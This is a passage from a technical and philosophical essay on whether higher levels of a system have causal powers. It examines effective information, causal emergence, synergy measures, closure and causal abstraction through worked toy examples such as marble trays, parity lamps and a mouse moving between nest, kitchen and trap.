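where c is the list and w is whatever else affects it, such as past experience. Ohmura and colleagues call a change in the list a "supervenient cause", and the resulting change in the parts "supervenient causation". P plays the role of the "I" that starts an action. Without P, the list would never change, and the higher level would drop out as before. They argue that the model meets all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, though they admit that it isn't yet clear how the system would come up with meaningful goals.

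A programmable thermostat works in much the same way. At seven in the morning, its timer raises the target from 16 to 20 degrees. The room is no colder than a minute earlier, but the error is now 4 degrees, so the heater comes on. Here x is the temperature, c is the target and P is the timer's program. The target doesn't depend on the room's temperature, just as the list doesn't depend on the functions. But the timer is just another physical part, and nobody concludes that the thermostat has a higher level with causal powers of its own.

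Ohmura and colleagues would reply that a target of 20 degrees relies on a scale that people agreed on, whereas their equations concern relations between the system's own functions, which it can rearrange to produce new goals. That would make the system more flexible than a thermostat, and perhaps more of an agent, but the causation is no different, because some physical part must still store the list. In *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) attribute the changes in the list to a neural mechanism. If we include those neurons among the parts, one set of laws covers everything. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi concede that their formulas describe an ordinary single-level system unless we add an asymmetry between cause and effect.

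Ohmura (2026) defends the model by distinguishing physical from causal descriptions of a system. In the physical description, earlier states may determine everything that happens. He argues that the question of whether every physical event has a sufficient physical cause arises only in the causal description, where the answer can be no. This distinction makes his position consistent, but it also means that the extra causation comes from the choice of description. The model makes no predictions beyond those of feedback control with a changing target.

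The model is more useful as a design. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi point out that the system must adjust faster than its goals change, since a system that kept changing its goals before reaching any wouldn't behave consistently. One could look for these two speeds in an animal or a robot. Finding the list would be harder, and Ohmura and colleagues say it is unclear how an experimenter could intervene on it in a real brain, because the method depends on how the brain stores the list.

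## Measuring causal strength at a higher level

Ohmura and colleagues rejected the macro agent because the states of its black boxes drop out of the equations once we include the states of the gates. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a similar case against mental causes, known as the exclusion argument, and it applies to any whole made of parts. Suppose a hungry mouse turns towards some cheese. Each of these claims about it looks reasonable:

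1. The mouse's hunger causes the turn.
2. Hunger isn't the same thing as any particular pattern of firing neurons, since different patterns can amount to hunger.
3. Hunger still depends on the neurons and can't change unless they do.
4. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so some pattern of firing neurons was enough for the turn.
5. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, such as two bullets hitting the same target at once.

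The claims can't all be true. If the neurons were enough to cause the movement, hunger would have to be a second sufficient cause every time a hungry mouse moved, which is too often to be a coincidence. Kim concluded that hunger must either be physical or do nothing. By the same reasoning, an ant colony or a firm would cause nothing beyond what its parts already cause.

Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, describes an emergent whole as one that depends materially on its parts but is also autonomous, which includes having effects distinct from theirs. According to *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation*, she recognises only two strategies for answering the exclusion problem, which lead to strong and weak emergence. In strong emergence, the whole has a power that its parts lack, which contradicts claim 4. In weak emergence, the whole has only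 some of its parts' powers, so the two causes aren't separate in the way claim 5 requires. Ohmura's two sets of laws are closer to strong emergence.

James Woodward's interventionist account of causation offers a less drastic reply. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Suppose the mouse's neurons fired in pattern 17, one of many patterns that amount to hunger and send it towards the cheese. Without pattern 17, another hunger pattern would probably have occurred and the mouse would still have gone towards the cheese, but without hunger it would have stayed where it was. Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that a cause must make a difference, meaning that the effect occurs with it and doesn't occur without it. Hunger meets this condition but pattern 17 doesn't, so in this case the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

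Stephen Yablo calls this requirement proportionality, meaning that a cause should contain enough detail to account for the effect and no more. The proportional cause therefore depends on the effect. Pattern 17 may well be the proportional cause of the exact spot where the mouse's left hind paw landed. Kim's defenders can fairly object that he meant a cause that produces its effect, and that making a difference is a weaker relation. But the weaker relation has the advantage that we can test for it and perhaps measure its strength.

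### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed a way to compare causal strength at different levels. Their measure, effective information or EI, is the mutual information between a system's present and next state when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with all n states equally likely:

EI = (1/n) Σ_i D[ p(next | do(i)) ‖ p(next) ]

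Here do(i) means setting the system to state i, and p(next) is the average result over all states. D measures how far the result of one setting is from that average, so EI is the average difference a state makes to the future.

Suppose a tray has four compartments and contains one marble. Compartments 1, 2 and 3 are on the left and connect with one another, while a wall separates compartment 4 on the right. Each time someone shakes the tray, a marble on the left ends up in any of the three left compartments with equal probability, and a marble on the right stays put. If we start the marble in each compartment equally often, it also ends up in each equally often, so its next position has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing where it started leaves log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty in three cases out of four and none in the other, so

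EI = 2 − 0.75 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits

We can instead merge the three left compartments and record only which side the marble is on. Left leads to left and right leads to right, so this description has an EI of 1 bit. The coarser description has the higher EI even though it leaves out information about the marble's position. Hoel and his co-authors call this causal emergence.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains the gain by splitting EI into three quantities:

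determinism = 1 − H(next | present) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successor, so that we can infer little about where the system started from where it ended up. The remaining factor, log₂ n, measures the size of the description, and merging states always reduces it. A macro level can therefore have a higher EI only if it gains enough determinism, or loses enough degeneracy, to make up for its smaller size.

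| Description of the tray | Size in bits | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four compartments | 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 merged, 3 and 4 merged | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

All of the gain in the tray example comes from increased determinism. To show a gain from reduced degeneracy, we can tilt the tray so that a marble on the left always rolls into compartment 1. Every move is now certain, but three of the four starting positions lead to the same compartment, so degeneracy is 0.59 and EI is again 0.81 bits. Merging the left compartments raises EI to 1 bit, as before. Hoel gives a larger example, a deterministic network of six AND gates. Its EI is 2.43 bits at the micro level and 3 bits at the best macro level, where each state leads to a different next state.

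EI can differ greatly between levels. In a tray with 1,000 compartments, 999 of which connect, the micro description has an EI of about 0.01 bits, while the macro description, "left or right", still has 1 bit.

Hoel compares a macro description to an error-correcting code. Suppose a sender places the marble before the shake and a receiver reads its position afterwards. With a different symbol for each compartment, the sender tries to send 2 bits per shake, but many symbols arrive wrong. Using only the two sides sends 1 bit per shake, which always arrives correctly. Claude Shannon showed that every communication channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably, and for this tray it is 1 bit per shake. Hoel argues that a system also has a "causal capacity", and that sometimes only a macro description uses all of it.

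### From one winning scale to many

Searching for the highest EI leads to a single best description, which is awkward for something like a computer that we can usefully describe as circuits, machine code or an operating system. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, also found it counterintuitive that the original theory could exclude the micro level from a system's causal workings altogether. The new version measures what each level adds to those workings.

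It drops the size factor and scores a description by its causal primitives, which are sufficiency (how certain the effect is, given the cause) and necessity (how far the effect depends on that cause). Determinism and the absence of degeneracy are the informational versions of these, and the combined score is

CP = determinism − degeneracy

CP is 1 when each state leads with certainty to a different state. If we merge the tray's left compartments one at a time, CP rises from 0.41 to 0.58 to 1. The four-compartment description contributes 0.41, merging two left compartments adds 0.17, and merging the remaining one with them adds 0.42. In Hoel's original version, the macro level displaced the micro level by scoring higher, but now the micro level's 0.41 still counts.

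Under the new version, a system can also show causal emergence when EI doesn't rise. Suppose a tray has eight compartments, with a wall down the middle and four connected compartments on each side. EI is 1 bit whether we record the compartment or the side, so there is no emergence under the original theory. But CP rises from 0.33 to 1 when we record the side instead of the compartment. Hoel uses a similar system to argue that EI underestimates causal emergence.

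Without the size factor, CP doesn't reflect how many different effects a device can produce. In 2016 Hoel defended EI by comparing an ordinary light switch with a dial that has 256 settings, each producing a different brightness. EI is 1 bit for the switch and 8 bits for the dial, which seems right because the dial gives much more control over the light. CP is 1 for both. Hoel replies that the size factor is unnecessary once we track contributions across levels, and that anyone who wants a single detailed description can put it back.

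Hoel also measures how widely the contributions are spread. If p_i is the share of the total gain that comes from step i, the emergent complexity is

EC = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The two steps in the four-compartment tray account for 29% and 71% of the gain, which gives an EC of 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. Hoel compares two eight-state systems whose best macro descriptions each have two states. The first has little structure between the micro level and the top, and its EC is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the rest, which makes intermediate descriptions more important and raises EC to 2.07 bits.

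This calculation follows one route from the micro level to the top, but there are usually many. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight states in 4,140. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) consider every grouping and credit each one with its gain over the best finer grouping beneath it. In one five-state system, a starting state leads into a pair of states that alternate, and then into a pair of end states. Only five of the 52 possible groupings contribute anything, and the grouping into start, cycle and end contributes most.

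However, the credits are hard to interpret as shares of a total. In the four-compartment tray, five of the 15 descriptions contribute: the original four compartments (0.41), each of the three ways of merging two left compartments (0.17 each), and the whole left side (0.42). These add up to about 1.35, although CP can't exceed 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions generally don't add up to the maximum. They mention Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, as a possible basis for a better scheme.

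They also tried to control where the contributions fall. In networks of 40 states, they varied how strongly each new state preferred to connect to states that already had many connections. Most contributions came from near the micro level when this preference was weak and from near the top when it was strong. Contributions were spread most widely in between. In another design, states form a ring, and the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 or stays put with probability 0.2. Merging only some of a ring's states gains nothing, but merging all of them gains a lot. They used rings to build seven-state systems in which only one macro description out of hundreds contributed.

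This could help engineers who want a system to work at a particular level. But Jansma and Hoel start by knowing every transition probability, which nobody does for an ant colony or a firm. They plan to apply the method to larger networks and eventually to real data.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The most serious technical objection is that the random interventions differ between the two levels. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, calls the gain in EI a "normalization issue". At the micro level, we start the marble in each of the four compartments equally often, so it starts on the left three quarters of the time. At the macro level, we start it on each side equally often, so the two calculations describe different experiments.

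If the marble starts on the left three quarters of the time in both experiments, the macro description also has 0.81 bits and the gain disappears. The gain also disappears if we use the macro experiment at the micro level, starting the marble in compartment 4 half the time and in each of the others a sixth of the time. The micro description then has 1 bit too. In general, a coarser description can never be more informative about the future when the experiments match, because anybody who knows the compartment also knows the side.

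Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* that matching the experiments would have absurd consequences. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to each. In practice, we flip the switch up and down equally often, as in a randomised trial, and look at the bulb.

That is a good reason to test the switch that way, but it doesn't show that the switch has more causal power than its atoms. If changing the experiment changes which level scores higher, the result is partly a fact about the experiment. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved EI is the only correct measure of causation, and says a better criticism would be to ask whether other measures give the same result.

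*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) finds causal emergence with many measures and several ways of choosing interventions. The only exception was overall EI when the interventions followed the observed frequencies of the states, the case Aaronson had raised. Hoel's 2025 version also no longer needs uniform interventions to detect emergence.

In the tray example, the newer measure, CP, is still higher for sides (0.81) than for compartments (0.41) when the marble is on the left three quarters of the time at both levels. Both descriptions carry the same 0.81 bits, and their CP differs only because we divide by 2 for four compartments and by 1 for two sides. The macro description makes fuller use of its smaller set of states, which is a real advantage, but it gives us no more information about what will happen.

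If we hold the effect fixed, the higher-level cause has an advantage only in necessity. Starting on the left and starting in compartment 1 both guarantee that the marble ends on the left, but the marble must start on the left to end there, and it needn't start in compartment 1. Sufficiency seems to show a clearer gain only when we change the effect too. Starting in compartment 1 makes any particular next compartment only one third likely, while starting on the left makes ending on the left certain, but ending on the left is also an easier result to guarantee. The advantage in necessity is List and Menzies's point about hunger, and it doesn't require counting bits or assuming a uniform distribution. It is probably the part of causal emergence that best survives Aaronson's criticism.

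### What it means to set a macro state

We can't put a marble "on the left" without putting it in some compartment. Hoel defines a macro intervention as an equal average over the micro states it covers. In the tray this is harmless because the three left compartments behave identically. Suppose instead that a mouse moves between its nest, a kitchen and a live trap from which it can't escape:

| Where the mouse is now | Nest in an hour | Kitchen in an hour | Trap in an hour |
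|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Kitchen | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Trap | 0% | 0% | 100% |

EI is 0.75 bits for the three locations and 0.76 bits if we merge nest and kitchen into "free", so the macro description has slightly higher EI. It gives a free mouse a 10% chance of being in the trap an hour later, but no individual mouse has that chance. The chance is 0% for a mouse in the nest and 20% for one in the kitchen, and we get 10% by putting half of our mice in each.

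*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this research, reports the criticism that some ways of merging states lead to this kind of ambiguity. It also reports that the result can depend on whether states or time steps are merged first. If we merge nest and kitchen first and then look two hours ahead, the chance of being trapped is 10% plus 10% of the remaining 90%, or 19%. If we follow the three locations for two hours and then merge, it is 17%, because more than half of the mice still free after the first hour are in the nest. The macro description omits this and assumes they are evenly split again.

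Hoel openly merged states that behave differently. In one of his eight-state examples from 2016, seven states have different transition probabilities, and merging them still raises EI from 0.81 to 1 bit. In 2025 he used a check from earlier research that discards macro descriptions whose behaviour over time doesn't match that of the micro level. A strict application of this check would exclude "free" and "trapped". But Jansma and Hoel dropped the check later that year, saying it made no significant difference to their results, and they didn't publish the data for that claim.

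The check seems worth keeping for anyone who wants to act on a macro description. A description that gives the risk as 10% when the actual risk is always either 0% or 20% would be a poor guide to where to release a mouse.

### Better explanations or new powers

Even if the measure worked perfectly, it might not show that higher levels have new causal powers. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that EI measures only how good a causal explanation is. Any intervention on the whole is also an intervention on its parts, so a micro intervention achieves whatever the macro intervention does. He compares emergent macro levels to Dennett's real patterns. On this view, EI helps us choose a level for our explanations but doesn't identify any additional causation in the system.

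Hoel replies, as Albantakis and colleagues did about the gates, that prediction is different from causation. If we knew the position and speed of every air particle in a room, we could predict that a thermostat would read 20 degrees. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles wasn't, because countless others would have given the same reading. Hoel accepts that the micro level determines everything at the macro level, and claims only that causal relationships at the macro level are less uncertain.

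Dewhurst and Hoel agree on more than their language suggests, since neither thinks the whole adds a force of its own. They disagree about whether a cause that fits its effect better should be called stronger. Hoel says it should, and this is a good answer to the view that higher levels have no causal role, but a better fit is not the new power that strong emergence requires.

The answer also depends on what the micro model includes. The shaken tray seems random at the micro level because we left out the motion of the hand and the marble's exact position. If we included them, we might be able to predict the marble's next compartment with certainty. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes when every micro state has exactly one successor and no two micro states share a successor. We don't know whether the deepest physical laws are like that, but he points out that working scientific models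 almost never are. The gain at the macro level is useful to a biologist who can't track every molecule, whatever the deepest laws are like.

EI doesn't measure whether an agent description fits a system, although Hoel told Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) that causal emergence is "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real". The four-compartment tray gets the highest score a two-state description can have, and nothing in it is an agent. The marble isn't trying to stay on the left, and it would roll around exactly as before if someone rewarded it for reaching compartment 4.

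A successful agent can also have no effective information (EI). Suppose a mouse can start in any of four squares and always reaches the cheese by the next time we look. Its starting square makes no difference to where it ends up, so its EI is 0 bits, and no grouping of the squares will raise it.

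## Measuring synergy and closure

As the marble tray example showed, a macro description can never predict better than the full micro state in the same experiment, but it can predict better than the parts taken one at a time. Several measures of emergence rely on this second fact.

Synergy is information that sources carry only jointly. Suppose we toss two fair coins and a light comes on if they differ (the exclusive-or rule, or XOR). Each coin alone shares 0 bits with the light, because the other coin is equally likely to match it or not. The two coins together determine whether the light is on, so they share 1 bit with it, and that bit is synergy.

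### Dividing information between two sources

In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which separates synergy from other kinds of information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend it as a common standard for claims that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

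I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

Red is redundant information, which each source carries on its own, as two thermometers in the same room do. Un₁ is the unique information that only the first source carries, and Un₂ is the same for the second. Syn is the synergy. In the coin example, both single-coin totals are 0 and no term can be negative, so Red, Un₁ and Un₂ are all 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

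Most cases are less clear, because the equations link three measurable quantities to four unknown terms. Researchers have to add a rule for one of the terms, and a common rule sets Red to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). For example, the two inputs of an AND gate, if fair and independent, together carry 0.81 bits of information about the output, and each alone carries 0.31. The rule counts all 0.31 bits as redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy.

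Riedl and Rosas also apply a second method to this gate, which defines synergy as the most information one could reveal about the output without revealing either input. The most informative thing to reveal is whether the inputs differ. If they do, the output is certainly off, and if they match, it is equally likely to be on or off. On average this lowers the uncertainty from 0.81 to 0.5 bits, so the synergy is 0.31 bits. The two methods give different values even for this gate, which has only four input combinations. Some of the properties that researchers want from a synergy measure contradict one another, so Riedl and Rosas conclude that no measure is best for every purpose.

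### Three tests for emergence

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, use these terms to define causal emergence. A macro variable V, computed from the present states of the parts, is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no part carries on its own. A stricter version requires that no group of up to k parts carries that information either. They prove that a system has at least one emergent variable exactly when its parts have synergy about its future.

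Hoel's approach sets the system to each state equally often. Rosas and colleagues object that this may count transitions the system never makes, so they use the probabilities with which states actually occur. Their measure can therefore be computed from recorded data, but it is "causal" only in the sense that the present helps to predict the future.

Riedl and Rosas restate the approach as three tests. The test of emergence capacity measures synergy without needing a proposed macro variable. For each pair of parts, the present states are the sources and the pair's joint next state is the target. We calculate the synergy for every pair and take the median.

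The unique-information criterion tests a particular macro variable:

Un(V_t; X_{t+1} | X_t) > 0

X_t is the list of all the parts' states at time t. The bar here means "that no part of X_t has by itself". Its usual meaning, "for someone who already knows", would always give zero, because anybody who knew the complete micro state could work out V. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test, but it requires the probabilities of all the micro states.

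The practical criterion needs much less data:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

Ψ is what V predicts about its own next value, minus what each part separately predicts about that value. Given some assumptions about the decomposition, a positive Ψ is enough to show emergence, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive.

Suppose three lamps switch on or off at random every second, but whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even never changes. Let V be this parity. V predicts its own next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Each lamp is lit half of the time whether the parity is odd or even, so no single lamp helps predict V, and Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1. The unique-information criterion also gives 1 bit. The pairwise test gives 0, because two lamps provide no information about the parity without the third. A median over pairs can therefore completely miss synergy among three or more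 parts.

Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, because the parity influences its own next value although no single lamp influences it or is influenced by it. In another of their examples, the parity determines whether the first lamp will be lit next, and the other lamps are random. They call this downward causation, from the whole to a part. That label may suggest more than the example contains. To build it, we would run a wire from every lamp to the first one, and the lamps acting jointly through those wires would fully account for the first lamp's behavior.

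### Redundant parts and unrelated parts

Suppose one coin toss sets ten lamps all on or all off, and they stay that way. Let V be their common state. V predicts its own future perfectly, but each lamp also predicts V's future perfectly, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. The ten lamps all carry the same bit, and the formula subtracts it ten times.

A negative score is right for these lamps, since V is just the state of any one of them. But redundancy can also hide emergence elsewhere in the system. If we combine the three parity lamps with the ten copied lamps and let V record both the parity and the common state, V predicts 2 bits about its own future. The parts' separate predictions still add up to 10 bits, so Ψ is −8, although the parity is as emergent as before. Riedl and Rosas suggest considering a redundancy-corrected score from *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026).

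Rosas and colleagues met the same problem in a simulated flock of ten birds, using the flock's centre as V. When the birds hardly avoided one another, they circled a slowly moving centre. The centre predicted itself well, but each bird's position also predicted it, so Ψ was negative. When the birds avoided one another strongly, the flock broke up and the centre became unpredictable. Ψ was positive only at intermediate levels of avoidance. In the Game of Life, where V recorded which types of moving pattern were on the grid, Ψ was 0.58 over 1,000 steps.

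A positive score can be misleading too. Suppose two lamps are each set on or off by a separate coin toss and never change, as in Biehl's simplest universe. V is the number of lit lamps. It has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and its current value predicts its next value perfectly. Each lamp alone predicts 0.5 bits of V, so Ψ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, even though the lamps are independent and Biehl's own test classifies them as an aggregate. Adding up unrelated things creates synergy about the total, because one lamp's state tells you more about the total if you already know the other's.

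Here too, the amount of synergy depends on the redundancy rule. Each lamp carries 1 bit about the pair's next state, and together they carry 2 bits. Under the common rule, the lamps share 1 redundant bit, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. A rule that gave unrelated lamps no redundancy would also give them no synergy, and the positive Ψ would no longer show emergence. The proof in *Reconciling emergences* covers only decompositions that meet certain conditions, and such a rule would break at least one of them.

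### Levels that run on their own

We can also ask whether predicting a macro level requires information about its parts. A line of computer code that adds a and b gives the same result whatever the individual electrons in the chip are doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when natural systems have levels like this and define three kinds of closure. Let X be the micro process and Z a macro variable computed from it.

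Z has informational closure if the micro history adds nothing to what Z's own history predicts about Z:

I(X's past; Z's future | Z's past) = 0

In the group of four on-off cells that works like a thermostat, the number of lit cells is closed because the next count depends only on the present one. For the mouse that moves between nest, kitchen and trap, the states "free" and "trapped" are not closed, because a free mouse's risk of being trapped depends on whether it is in the nest or the kitchen.

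To test whether Z is causally closed, we group the histories of Z and then the micro histories, both by what they predict about Z's future. If the two sets of groups match one to one, Z's own history contains every distinction that matters for its future, and Z is causally closed.

To define computational closure, Rosas and colleagues treat such groups as the states of a machine that changes state as new observations arrive. They build one machine that forecasts the micro level from micro histories and another that forecasts Z from Z's histories. Z is computationally closed if we can obtain its machine by merging states of the micro machine. The macro level then carries out part of the whole system's computation.

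They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If Z depends only on the present micro state, either one also implies computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose we record a series of fair coin tosses on a stack of cards and deal them one at a time. The front of each card shows one toss, and the back shows the next. The fronts alone look completely random, so their machine has a single state. Merging all the states of any machine gives this one-state machine, so the fronts are computationally closed. They aren't informationally closed, because anyone who reads the back of a card knows the next front.

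Causal and informational closure coincide, which is less surprising given that both definitions are about forecasts. Mr Jones's grass was always green, so its colour was causally closed by this definition, even though locking the sprinkler off turned it brown. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if the system is fully observed or its probabilities stay the same when somebody intervenes.

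Closure is useful when those conditions hold. One of their examples is a gas of 40 molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. The gas has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) arrangements, but only 41 possible counts for the left chamber. With z molecules on the left, the count falls with probability qz/40 and rises with probability q(40 − z)/40. These probabilities depend only on the count, so we can simulate it exactly without tracking individual molecules, and control it as well as possible by setting only the count.

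A system can have several closed levels at once. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker on a network made of tightly connected communities, two with ten nodes each and three with twenty. The walker's present community is enough to predict its next community, and the size of its present community is enough to predict the size of its next one. Both levels are closed, so we don't need to search for a single best scale.

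### Adding to the parts or ignoring them

Emergence in the sense of *Reconciling emergences* means that the macro variable adds information beyond each part. Closure means that we can run the macro level without looking at the parts. Either can occur without the other:

| System and macro variable | Macro predicts itself (bits) | Parts' separate predictions, added up | Ψ | Full micro state predicts macro | Closed? |
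|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parity lamps, parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Ten copied lamps, common state | 1 | 10 | −9 | 1 | yes |
| Parity lamps with a disturbing lamp, parity | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 1 | no |
| Cards with the next toss on the back, front | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | no |

The disturbing lamp is a fourth lamp that lights up at random in one second out of ten and, when lit, reverses the parity of the other three. The parity is still emergent, because it predicts its own next value and no single lamp does. But it is no longer closed, because knowing whether the fourth lamp is lit removes the remaining uncertainty about that value.

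If a firm's strategy is emergent, interviewing its employees one at a time would miss something about its future. An analyst could forecast a closed strategy without interviewing anybody. A strategy could be closed without being emergent, for example because every employee repeats the same plan.

Closure also has trivial cases. A stream of pure noise is informationally closed because nothing at any level predicts it, and two identical copies of a process appear as two separate closed levels. Rosas and colleagues deal with both cases by comparing the machines. Noise has a machine with only one state, so it computes nothing. The two copies have the same machine, so they count as one computation.

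### Choices, sample sizes and chance

A full decomposition soon becomes too large to calculate. It has four terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider six or more sources intractable. Researchers can instead examine pairs or triplets, or calculate a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy. But pairs miss the parity of three lamps, and a balance near zero could mean that both are absent or both are large. Closure is also hard to test on data from a large system, because the machines can have very many states.

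Small samples make information look larger than it is. Suppose we toss two unrelated coins twice each. In a quarter of cases, each coin shows one head and one tail, so the record looks like a perfect relationship worth 1 bit. In all other cases it shows 0 bits, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. Estimates of mutual information can't fall below zero, so no underestimates offset these overestimates. Synergy is calculated by subtracting some of these estimates from others, so their errors can add up.

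In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applies these tests to agents playing a guessing game and takes several precautions. He divides each agent's guesses into only two categories, adds half a count to every possible outcome so that none has a count of zero, and repeats the analysis with other estimators and another redundancy rule. He also compares each score with scores from shuffled data. One kind of shuffle breaks the link between guesses and the agents who made them. Another shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which keeps each agent's own pattern but removes the alignment between agents. The time shift would also show that the two lamps are unrelated, because their score would stay about the same.

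Careful statistics can't settle the choice of parts and macro variable. *Reconciling emergences* states that emergence is always relative to a chosen division into parts. We could describe the three parity lamps by the state of lamp 1, the state of lamp 2 and the parity. This description contains the same information, since the first two lamps and the parity determine lamp 3. But the parity is now one of the parts, so Ψ falls from 1 to 1 − 1 = 0 and the emergence disappears. We may have good reasons to prefer the lamps as parts, such as that they are separate objects we can unplug, but those reasons don't come from the formula.

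Researchers also have to choose the macro variable, V. The same paper reports a positive score for a macaque's reaching movements, based on 64 electrodes on its brain. V was the wrist position that a trained program predicted from all the electrodes together. Such a program combines signals, so it is a good place to look for synergy, but a different program would have given a different V. Researchers have since begun to train programs to find a V with a high Ψ instead of guessing one. This makes testing on fresh data more important, because a search through many candidates can find one that scores well by chance. Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing the parts, the macro variable and the time step on theoretical grounds, and reporting at least one alternative for each.

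### Parity without a purpose

The parity lamps pass the tests in both senses, since their parity is emergent and closed. They may seem contrived, because something has to keep the parity fixed while the lamps change at random. Rosas and colleagues give an example that needs no such control. In a ring of on-off cells, each cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Every lit cell is counted three times, once by itself and once by each neighbour, so the parity of the number of lit cells never changes. On a ring of seven cells, for example, one lit cell becomes three. If all starting states are equally likely, the next parity can again be predicted perfectly from the current parity but not from any single cell, and Ψ is 1.

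If someone switches one cell in the ring, the parity changes from odd to even, and the ring then preserves the even parity just as reliably. A thermostat, by contrast, would act to bring the room back to 20 degrees after someone opened a window. The ring has no state to which it returns and no norm by which either parity would be a failure, so it meets neither the looser nor the stricter standards for an agent.

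## Modelling a group as one agent

The ring of cells has a higher level with its own rule, but nothing at that level has a goal. A group acts as one agent only if, at some level of description, something pursues a goal and interventions have the effects we would predict from that goal. To look for such a level, Jørgensen and colleagues first define what makes a variable in a causal model an agent, then ask whether a simpler model with one agent can stand in for a detailed model with several.

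### Agents in a causal game

Their detailed model is a causal game, a causal model in which several agents make decisions and one agent's best choice can depend on what the others do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduced these games and the mechanism variables that Kenton and colleagues used for the mouse on the ice.

Suppose Ann and Ben want to spend an evening together but must choose separately between the opera and a football match. If both choose the opera, Ann gets 2 points and Ben gets 1. If both choose football, Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

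A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, like the points here. Jørgensen and colleagues compute utilities from the variables in the model instead of giving each utility a variable of its own. In their example, one person wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer. If each person's utility were a separate variable, the two would move in opposite directions as a matter of logic, so a causal arrow between them would misrepresent the relationship.

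A rationality relation lists, for each set of circumstances, the policies that a rational agent with a given utility might adopt. The circumstances c include the other agents' policies and the rules that determine outcomes. Under best response, the list contains the policies with the highest expected utility:

π ∈ argmax over π′ of E[U | π′, c]

If Ben goes to the opera with probability x, Ann can expect 2x points from the opera and 1 − x from football, so the opera is her best response when x is above 1/3. By the same calculation, Ben should choose the opera when Ann goes there with probability above 2/3. Game theorists call a pair of policies a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. This game has three Nash equilibria: both always choose the opera, both always choose football, or Ann chooses the opera two thirds of the time and Ben one third.

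In this framework, a variable is an agent if its policy is on the list in every set of circumstances. Ann is a non-trivial agent because her policy also varies with circumstances, switching from football to the opera as x passes 1/3. The list here contains best responses, but it could instead contain every policy within some margin of the best, which suits software that learns by trial and error.

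### When a simpler model is faithful

Total cholesterol adds together two types of cholesterol, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that raised LDL by ten units and a diet that raised HDL by ten would change the total equally but have opposite effects on the risk, so "raise total cholesterol" has no single result. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use this bad coarse-graining to explain why experiments conflicted when doctors treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some found that raising it increased the risk, and others found that raising it lowered the risk.

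Causal abstraction is the study of when a high-level causal model avoids this problem. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, while the high-level model has variables only for the number of yes votes in each group and for which side won.

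Suppose the first advertisement raises the chance of a yes vote in the first group from 40% to 60%, and voters decide independently. We can work out its effect on the group by two routes. We can run the advertisement in the low-level model, simulate 33 separate votes and count them. Or we can run it in the high-level model, which draws the count directly from the right distribution, with an average of 19.8. The high-level model is faithful if both routes always lead to the same place:

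τ(P_low[i]) = P_high[ω(i)] for every permitted intervention i

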